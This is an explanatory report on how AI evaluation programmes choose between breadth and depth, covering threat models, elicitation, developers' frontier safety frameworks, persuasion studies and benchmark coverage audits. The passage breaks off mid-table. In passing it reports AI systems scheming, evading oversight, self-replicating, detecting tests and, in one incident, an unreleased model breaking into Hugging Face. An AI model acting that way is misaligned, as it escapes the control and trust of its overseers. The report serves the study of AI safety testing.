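# Broad and focused evaluation of AI systems: what test programmes cover, what they miss and how to choose

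## What makes an evaluation programme narrow or broad?

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Testers give the system questions or tasks and study its responses. The companies that build AI models evaluate their own systems, and government institutes, non-profit groups and universities run further tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that a developer may make a model decline hacking requests from the public if tests show it is good at hacking, or postpone its release if it lies or does things nobody assigned.

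The same AI model may write software, advise a patient and carry out tasks on the web, and each of these uses can go wrong in many ways. No organisation can test for everything, so evaluators have to decide how many kinds of harm to look for and how thoroughly to look for each. Under their published safety policies, AI developers typically monitor two to four areas of risk, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). These are usually cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Supporters of this focus argue that the worst harms deserve the most effort, and that convincing tests for them are too expensive to repeat across a long list of risks. Critics argue that a short list leaves everyday harms unmeasured and will miss harms its writers did not foresee.

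### From a worry to a test

A single evaluation can be one small task. For example, testers give a model a program with a security flaw, and the model passes if it exploits the flaw and retrieves a hidden piece of text. An evaluation suite is a set of evaluations that testers run together on a system, such as sixty of these programs in five programming languages. An evaluation portfolio is everything an organisation runs, viewed in terms of how it divides limited money, staff and time among risks. A company with twelve testers, for instance, might put eight on hacking, three on biology and one on everything else.

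A well-designed test starts from a threat model, a stated account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and with which capabilities. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cybersecurity. An official must decide whether to allow a model that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried about insiders, developers who already work at the site. Insiders can already program and know the site, so help with those things matters little. But they may lack the skill to move between computers inside the network while running harmful code, so the test suite should measure how well the model can help with that.

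The last step is to fix a capability threshold. A developer's threshold is the level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. In the official's case, the threshold is code that spreads through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold before anyone sees a result. Each of these choices makes the test more focused but also leaves something out. For example, the official would learn very little from this suite about attackers who start from outside the network.

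Testers cannot stage a real attack to see whether a model helps with it, so they use a proxy task, a safe or cheap task in place of the harmful or costly one they care about. For biological weapons, *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, mentions checking whether a model gives accurate scientific information, or whether people with access to it draw up a hypothetical plan faster. A proxy can differ greatly from the task it stands for. Several groups have measured hacking ability with problems from a well-known security competition, but Gekker and colleagues point out that some of those problems are general computer-science puzzles, including one that is essentially a maze search.

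The result also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in its first test. Another project then used different scaffolding (software that supplies a model with tools and lets it work in steps), and the same model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts.

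All of this concerns capability evaluations, which test what a system can do when testers help it do its best. Propensity evaluations test what a system tends to do when nobody steers it towards the behaviour being tested. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group. It could pass any test of skill and still assign work unfairly.

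Abilities and tendencies require different mathematical models. In a standard model from educational testing, a test-taker with ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and a sets how steeply the curve rises. More ability always raises the chance of success in this model, but too much of a tendency can lower it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore model a tendency by multiplying a rising curve by a falling one, A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), where θ is now the level of the tendency and A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. They illustrate this with a choice between 10 dollars for certain, an even chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The average payoffs are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so a model should take the second option, but a timid model would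 take the first and a reckless one the last.

In experiments on six families of models, capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. The evidence is modest, because one of the four tendencies was a preference for red over blue and the questions were deliberately easy, but it suggests that a programme made up only of capability tests misses part of what determines behaviour.

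### Four senses of breadth

In the plainest sense, an evaluation programme is broad if it tests for many kinds of risk. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the law on general-purpose AI (GPAI). Developers who sign it must always consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a process for identifying others, drawing on a much longer list that includes public mental health, privacy and discrimination.

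Whether a selection counts as narrow depends on the list it is compared with. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) deliberately leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition covered. But it does discuss labour markets and human autonomy, which fall outside the two to four areas that developers' policies usually cover. Coverage, the share of risks, users or settings that a suite examines, is therefore meaningful only relative to a stated list.

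Breadth can also mean how many languages, types of user, tools and conversation lengths the testers try within a single risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when the request came in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. A checklist with "weapons" ticked would not reveal this kind of gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in a set of 40 benchmarks (fixed, standard tests) for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. Most categories of risk had at least one benchmark, but the six benchmarks for an agent's memory and stored state all put pressure on the agent through its environment, and all ran in a sandbox (an isolated test setting).

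A programme's breadth also depends on what it tests, which may be the bare model, the product around it or the effect on people and society. CSET separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of what happens when someone uses them. An uplift study, for instance, compares how people perform a task with and without the model. In a 2024 study of biological attack planning, participants' success had more to do with differences in their expertise than with access to a language model. That finding applies to the models of that time, and questions put to the model alone could not have produced it. Context also changes what a score means. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the same classification test carries different weight in a hospital and in an entertainment recommendation service. But Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that moving from a model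 to a system to several interacting systems brings in many more sources of variation, and called the result "a mess".

Finally, a programme may look only for the harms on its list, or it may also search for harms that nobody has listed. A benchmark with fixed questions looks only for listed harms. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system behave badly, can do either, depending on how much freedom the testers have. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* commit to some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, recommends that benchmark authors at least write down which types of risk their benchmark excludes.

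A programme can be broad in one of these senses and narrow in the rest. One company might test for twenty kinds of harm by asking a bare model single questions in English. Another might test only for fraud, but in thirty languages, on the finished product, and let testers try whatever they think of. Both could call their programme broad, so a reader comparing them would need to know in what sense each one is.

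### Depth

Depth is how realistic the tests for one risk are and how much effort testers put into them. For hacking, a shallow test is a multiple-choice quiz, where a model may get the right answer by guessing or by eliminating the wrong ones. A realistic task on a working network is deeper, and a trial in which people attempt such tasks with and without the model is deeper still. Deep tests take labour. CSET's *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?* describes early work on whether models could copy themselves to a new server, in which researchers at METR, a non-profit evaluator, completed some of the harder steps by hand so that they could test the model on each of the remaining steps.

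Giving a model the same quiz in forty languages adds variety within a risk but not depth, because the test is still a quiz. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* distinguishes between breadth and depth. Signatories run lighter-touch evaluations at set points during a model's life and increase "the breadth and/or depth" of assessment according to what they find. For a full assessment, they must also match the elicitation that the relevant attackers could achieve, which is a requirement of depth.

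Gekker and colleagues think that one excellent evaluation rarely supports a meaningful conclusion, and that many poor ones usually do no better. This is the judgement of practitioners rather than an experimental result, and they say their guidelines still need validation. They leave the hard part, deciding how to balance the number of evaluations against their quality, to whoever controls the budget.

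### One hundred tester-days

Suppose a team has 100 tester-days (five people for twenty working days) and a list of ten risks from a new AI assistant, including fraud, leaks of private data, bad medical advice and help with hacking. Suppose also that five days on one risk is enough to run an existing set of questions and check the odd answers, and that ten days is enough to add some new tasks and a few more languages. Fifty-five days would allow realistic tasks, specialist testers and serious elicitation, and a hundred would also allow a trial with human participants.

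| Plan | Days on hacking | Days on each of the other nine risks | What the team can conclude if it finds nothing | What it cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one | 100 | 0 | Attackers no better equipped than the team are unlikely to get serious help with the kinds of hacking it tried | Anything about the other nine risks |
| Even split | 10 | 10 | None of the ten risks shows a problem that is easy to find | That any of the ten is safe against a skilled or patient user |
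| One deep, nine shallow | 55 | 5 | Realistic hacking tasks turned up no serious help, and quick checks of the other nine raised no alarm | That the other nine hold no problem that takes more than five days to find |

Spending all hundred days on hacking gives the strongest single result. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests can in principle rule out misuse by people whom the testers outperform, and the extra time helps the testers outperform more of the people who might misuse the system, though probably not a state's intelligence service. The team has no results on fraud or medical advice, and readers could easily mistake that gap for evidence that the system is safe in those areas.

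With ten days on each risk, the team can at least compare the risks and catch failures that are easy to find. But in that time it might only get a result like GPT-4 Turbo's 5% and never reach the 71%.

The third plan uses the five-day checks as screening tests, which are quick and shallow and help the team decide where to test more deeply. Its weakness is that the team has already assigned every day, so if the fraud check turns up something alarming, the follow-up has to come out of the 55 days for hacking. It therefore makes sense to do the screening first. None of the three plans leaves time for an eleventh risk. Which plan would uncover the most trouble depends on how quickly new findings become rarer as the team spends more days on one risk, and on how much worse some harms are than others.

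Evaluation teams often have limited time and access to the model. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, said it had four business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least twenty are often necessary. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers often share a single rate-limited connection to the model and quickly reach its usage caps, so extra staff would not always help.

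### What a passed test supports

When a system does something dangerous in a test, the testers know it can do at least that much. A pass is weaker evidence, because it shows only that this system, with this set-up, did not do it on these items. Better elicitation, a different language or a longer conversation might change the result.

A pass has a margin of error even for the kinds of request a test covers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 250 prompts drawn at random from real user requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1.2%, because a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of passing all 250: (1 − 0.012)^250 ≈ 0.05. A service that handles a million such requests a day could then give about 12,000 harmful answers daily. Most test suites are not random samples of real use, so their results are an even less certain guide to how often a model will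 give harmful answers in use.

Some tests do not measure what people cite them for. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares eight widely used suites and observes that people cite all of them for the same kind of claim about whether a model is fit to deploy. One of the eight, XSTest, includes 250 safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too much. A model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score on those prompts.

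A good result on one risk does not reliably predict a good result on another. *DeepSight* (2026) scored 14 models on nine dimensions of severe risk and found that no model was safest on all nine, and that some with top overall scores still did badly on particular dimensions. Results may still carry over from one area to another, but anyone who relies on this needs separate evidence for it.

The same care applies to safety cases, which are structured arguments, based on evidence, that a system is safe. Google DeepMind published one to show that a model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether the argument was meant to cover a human misusing a model that was also scheming, or harm from plain mistakes. It advises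 reviewers to establish which part of the "risk universe" a safety case is intended to cover.

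## Why did safety testing concentrate on a few catastrophic capabilities?

Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University published HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), an early attempt to measure language models broadly, in 2022. They ran many models on the same tasks and scored them on bias and toxicity as well as accuracy. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) observed that researchers could by then test for racial and gender bias, truthfulness, toxicity, the copying of protected text and much else, but that very few were deliberately testing for extreme risks. The paper used that term for harms such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order.

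Shevlane and colleagues argue that developers often find out what a general-purpose model can do only after training it. The model may have learned to hack or deceive without anyone trying to teach it, and people could then misuse those skills or the model could use them harmfully by itself. The paper lists nine capabilities that developers should test for: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI systems, situational awareness (such as detecting when it is being tested) and spreading copies of itself. It suggests treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals.

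In the original case for testing dangerous capabilities, Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out two kinds of harm. Some harms depend mostly on how AI interacts with politics, the economy and society, and testing the model reveals less about those. Others come from a model doing an important job badly, and they thought existing tests of accuracy and robustness suited those best. They presented their proposal as an addition to existing tests, so they assumed that broader testing would continue.

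Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the co-authors. About a year later, all three companies had published a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties capability thresholds to tests and safeguards. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed later that year, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

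Anthropic calls the principle behind its Responsible Scaling Policy an if-then commitment. For example, if a model's knowledge of biology could help someone create a dangerous weapon, then the company should introduce stricter safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on how the policy developed, describes the hope that companies would tie capabilities to threat models and that their voluntary practices might become a minimum standard for regulation. A company can write an if-then commitment only about a capability it can name and test, and it must prepare a response for each one, so policies of this kind were always likely to cover only a few capabilities.

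### How a harm becomes a test

Biology shows how the method works. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. The harm is a biological attack that kills or gravely injures thousands of people.
2. The pathway is a novice, someone with only basic technical training, who sets out to make a known biological threat. OpenAI divides the work into five stages, from the first idea to release.
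3. The missing ability is whatever the novice cannot already do with ordinary tools. Facts from a textbook are easy to find, but working out why a laboratory procedure has failed usually takes experience.
4. The proxy tasks are questions that specialists have written about each stage, including how to solve problems in the laboratory. OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses to answer, because an attacker might find a way round the refusals.
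5. The threshold, which OpenAI calls High, is meaningful help to a novice beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI also fixes in advance a score on the automated tests that would suggest a model may have reached it.
6. The safeguards are stronger security and protection against misuse, which must be in place before release.

A higher threshold, Critical, covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole process without people. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

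Google DeepMind similarly identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls this minimum a critical capability level.

A model can answer specialists' questions very well and still be of little use to a novice doing lab work. OpenAI therefore follows the automated tests, where necessary, with what it calls deep dives, such as red-teaming by human experts or laboratory studies by outside groups.

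### What a deep test demands

Hong and colleagues ran one of these laboratory studies, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Leading models were already outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. The trial tested whether that skill would help beginners do real laboratory work.

The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or the internet alone. They registered their methods in advance, fixed their statistical analysis before learning who was in which group, and had independent judges assess the results. The main endpoint was completing the core sequence of laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of the people with language models did, compared with 6.6% of those without.

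With about 76 people in each group, that is roughly four people against five. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the models helped novices finish the work, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the models raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%, by a standard power calculation, so it would probably have missed a doubling.

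Even so, this was the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Earlier hands-on laboratory studies had no more than about ten participants or covered only short tasks. The trial's result applies only to one kind of user and to models from mid-2025, which newer models had already overtaken when the paper came out in February 2026. Written tests alone would have made the models look more dangerous than the trial could confirm, so the extra depth was worthwhile. But a developer is unlikely to pay for such a trial on each of twenty risks for every model release.

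### The case for focus

The most obvious reason to concentrate on a few risks is their severity. OpenAI says it set a high bar for its framework so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic says its first Risk Report, a regular assessment under its revised policy, concentrates on a small number of especially salient catastrophic risks.

Severity is a good reason to test for catastrophes, but it doesn't justify giving other risks almost no attention. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that would kill a million people. That comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year, ten times as many as from an everyday fault that kills 100 people every year. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll from the attack is only 10 a year, and the everyday fault is the larger problem. Nobody can measure to within a factor of 100 the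 chance of an event that has never happened, so we can't tell which of these risks is larger.

Irreversibility is a better argument for testing before release in particular, because early testing is most useful when the harm can't be reversed. If a model gives poor advice about tax returns, the company can correct it after users complain, but it can't undo an epidemic. It also can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) once someone has stolen or published them, and Google DeepMind warns that anyone who holds the weights may be able to strip out the safeguards.

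The people and time needed to do this work well are also scarce. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams needed longer to improve elicitation. Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In response, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Although it was well funded, the company struggled to test even a short list of risks properly, and a longer list would have made that harder unless it had hired more testers.

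Finally, a focused test can lead directly to a decision. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already paused some work in August, when it only suspected that Astra had met the threshold, and many research jobs related to Astra or hacking had to wait until they met a tougher security standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Probably no bias benchmark has led a developer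 to take such disruptive measures.

This is good evidence that thresholds can change what a company does, but OpenAI was also responding to a recent incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Companies can also change their commitments. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, and it was still rewriting the framework two weeks before it gave Astra that label.

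Defenders of the frameworks would add that these policies were never meant to cover everything a company tests. OpenAI says its other safety work addresses many less severe harms, and Google DeepMind says its framework complements a wider set of practices. The frameworks therefore shouldn't be read as complete lists. But if a company finds a serious problem outside its framework, no published threshold in the framework commits it to act. Audits of coverage would have to check whether other tests cover the remaining risks.

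### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it chooses. Since April 2025 it has tracked a capability, which means testing for it at every major release and preparing safeguards, only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: testers have, or can build, evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
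3. Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused this outcome with the tools of 2021, at least at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

The plausibility criterion makes sense for focused tests, because testers need a possible pathway to harm in mind before they can set a task. But it is a poor reason to stop looking for other dangers, because a danger nobody has thought of will fail the criterion until somebody thinks of it, which may be after the harm has happened.

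Measurability is harder to defend as a reason for leaving a risk out. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to a list of research categories, which it studies without formal thresholds. Its main reasons were that building a weapon requires scarce materials and equipment, and that researchers can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Scarcity does lower the risk, but secrecy only makes it harder to measure. OpenAI still tests whether its models refuse requests for help with such weapons, but a company that applies the measurability criterion strictly will tend to track the dangers that are easiest to test.

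The severity criterion probably shortens the list the most, and which risks remain depends on how harm is measured. Shevlane and colleagues included political and social disruption in their definition of extreme risk, even a significant decline in the quality of public debate. OpenAI counts deaths, injuries and financial losses, and an analyst might have no defensible estimate of any of these for a stolen election. Counting harm by incident can also leave out serious harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy that the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, includes among severe harms a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A chatbot that contributed to one death a week would contribute to more than 50 in a year but might never meet that test.

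The "net new" criterion excludes less than it seems to. Fraud is an old crime, but it would qualify if one person with a laptop could defraud a million people at once. The criterion does exclude harms that a model adds nothing to, which seems right because withholding the model wouldn't prevent them.

OpenAI has a good reason to rely less on pre-release testing for harms that are neither sudden nor permanent, because it can watch for them in use and correct the product. But this works only if the company is watching and has a measure that would reveal the problem. Slow harms are easy to miss because no single day looks alarming. Whether a harm would be sudden or permanent is therefore more useful for deciding when to measure it than for deciding whether to measure it at all.

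### Persuasion as a test case

The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, but version 2, dated 15 April 2025, removed it. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent OpenAI models had already reached "medium" risk in this area. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than medium risk, so a higher persuasion rating could have blocked a release under the old rules. There is no evidence that OpenAI removed persuasion for this reason, but the possibility of a blocked release made the change look convenient.

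OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, particularly its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as laws and technical standards for showing where content came from. It promised to deal with the rest through rules against political manipulation, continued research, and investigations of people who use its products for influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the new version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

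Fortune reported that experts were divided over the update as a whole. Some praised OpenAI for clearer risk categories and more attention to emerging threats, such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk, though he added that some of his criticisms also applied to other developers.

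OpenAI's defenders reasonably point out that if a model scored alarmingly high on a persuasion test, it wouldn't be obvious which safeguard the developer should add. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous questions about pathogens, but it can't train one to refuse to be convincing without ruining it for teaching, giving advice or writing a cover letter. An influence campaign may also be easier to recognise from the behaviour of many accounts than from the ability of one model.

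Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current wording, a model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and if this can reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. A company representative told Axios that the company had developed a new set of evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

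Google DeepMind agrees with much of what OpenAI says about the nature of the risk. It calls its threshold exploratory, says research on the subject is at an early stage, and notes that the harm would unfold more slowly than in other areas and that society could defend itself. It therefore concludes that very costly security measures are unjustified, but it keeps the threshold. OpenAI had much less room for such a compromise because its criterion requires harm to be instant or irreversible.

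Google DeepMind (2026) also describes one way to measure the risk of manipulation. Researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign them to material without AI or to a model with explicit or non-explicit steering, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. The study covers both how well manipulation works and how likely the model is to attempt it.

The best evidence on how persuasive models have become is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, with colleagues at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026). Its four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose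 their topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information very quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports a similar pattern. In large trials, persuasion depended more on how rich in facts a model's answers were than on tailoring them to the individual, although another study found a strong effect from tailoring.

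These results weaken parts of the case for leaving persuasion out. Researchers can measure persuasion, at least in text. The risk also looks net new, because nobody in 2021 could hire a persuader who beat world-class debaters and could talk to a million people at once. The pathway to harm is plausible enough that OpenAI now lists influence operations and election interference among the harms it has to consider.

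But persuading people with facts is not manipulation, and the experiments measured changes in conversation rather than deaths or economic losses, so OpenAI can still exclude persuasion on the grounds that its harm is not severe enough. That decision depends on a definition of severe harm that leaves out damage to politics, and a reader who thinks such damage can be catastrophic has good reason to reject it.

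### Which risks the frameworks name

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published policies in May 2026 because of the European Union's Code of Practice, whose signatories must always consider it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises how OpenAI follows the Code and also covers a Californian law on frontier AI. It sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation for managing the most serious risks, so the company now has two overlapping lists of risks.

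Anthropic's list is different again. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage by a model, and automated AI research. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and in May 2026 it changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

| Policy | Version | Risks it names | Treatment of manipulation |
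|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.3, May 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; high-stakes sabotage; automated AI research | No threshold |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Removed in this version |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Named, but without tiers |
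| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Exploratory threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Signatories must always consider it |

Biological and chemical weapons appear in every row, and so does some version of a model escaping human control or speeding up AI research. The agreement partly reflects shared worries among experts, but these policies have also borrowed from one another. OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its five criteria, and that its governance framework draws on METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies. The five similar lists are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if five groups had written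 them independently.

The UK government also narrowed its focus in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change gave more attention to some everyday crimes and less to other social harms. Research on persuasion has continued at the renamed institute, where both Hackenburg and Wagner work.

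## What do current evaluations cover, and what do they leave out?

A company's framework lists the risks the company has promised to watch for, but not what anyone has tested. To find that out, several research groups have collected a large number of tests or reports, chosen a list of risks, and counted how much of the collection deals with each one. Two of these audits have findings that seem contradictory but are probably both right, because the researchers counted different things. In one, researchers found no questions on some of the most catastrophic capabilities, which the frameworks are supposed to prioritise. In the other, researchers found that developers publish little about bias, privacy or pollution.

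### Public benchmarks

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how far popular public benchmarks could help a developer comply with the EU's Code of Practice. They took their list of risks from the Code, which names 13 capabilities (such as hacking and long-term planning) and nine propensities (such as discriminatory bias). They read the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 benchmarks that these companies use. They kept five of those, dropping tests of pure coding or mathematical skill, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, for a total of 194,955 questions. A language model sorted the questions by capability and propensity, and the researchers compared its labels with those that human experts had given a sample of 597 questions.

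On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions dealt with hallucination (stating false things as fact) and 31.2% with unreliable performance. About 7% covered the other twenty categories. No questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously.

The zeros are less surprising given what the collection contains. MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, makes up 59% of it, and the other five benchmarks are question sets too. To find out whether a model can copy itself to another server, a tester would have to give it access to a server and watch what it does, rather than set it an exam. The collection also leaves out a biology test from SecureBio, although the paper's own table shows that OpenAI and Anthropic both use it. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are not enough to show that a developer has assessed its risks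 properly, and the data support that. But the data can't show that developers neglect dangerous capabilities, because the collection doesn't include the tests that developers built for those capabilities.

The percentages are also a little odd. BBQ, a test of social bias, supplies 30% of the questions, so bias should account for a large share of the relevant ones, yet hallucination and unreliability together account for 92.8%. The sorting model may have put many BBQ questions under unreliability or classed them as irrelevant. The exact shares seem to depend a lot on how one language model classified the questions, and the zeros are probably more dependable than those shares.

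Developers do test for some of what these benchmarks lack. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviews the biological tests that developers describe in their model cards, the documents they publish with a new model. Automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Counting only benchmarks would therefore miss about half of OpenAI's biological tests and more than half of Anthropic's.

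Some of the other tests are far more demanding than a quiz. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which expert teams worked on biology problems with its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. Of the 16 participants given a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Participants' estimates of what they could have done without the model are weak evidence, but the trial is a serious attempt to test a catastrophic risk, and it would not appear in any count of public questions.

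Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have crossed its next threshold. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three publish the results of dangerous-capability tests, but they usually don't explain why those results, which often look strong, mean that the model is safe. Without that explanation, outsiders can't judge the conclusion, even if the developer has covered the risk thoroughly.

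*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark released since *Bench-2-CoP*, covers 94 categories of risk, including self-replication and loss of human control. Nearly all of the 22 models tested did well on familiar content risks such as hate speech and privacy, but much worse on risks from autonomous agents, scientific research, robots and loss of control.

Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have had the most time to train their models against familiar risks. If they are right, a suite that tests only those risks will make models look safer than they are. But the newer tests may instead be harder or less well checked. The benchmark has tens of thousands of data points across 94 categories, probably some hundreds in each, so it is much stronger on breadth than on depth.

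### What developers publish about social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) started from a completely different list, made up of seven kinds of impact: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It covered 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely from outsiders.

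Each report received a score from 0 to 3 for each impact. For bias, a report gets 0 if it doesn't mention the subject, 1 if it only says "We check for bias", 2 if it gives a result on a named benchmark, and 3 if it gives a result with enough detail for a reader to understand how the developer got it. The score measures how much a developer discloses, not the quality of the test or how biased the model is.

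The table below shows annual average scores for developers' release reports, calculated from Reuel and colleagues' quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models in each quarter. It leaves out the ten models released before 2022.

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Environment | Privacy | Financial cost | Labour | All seven |
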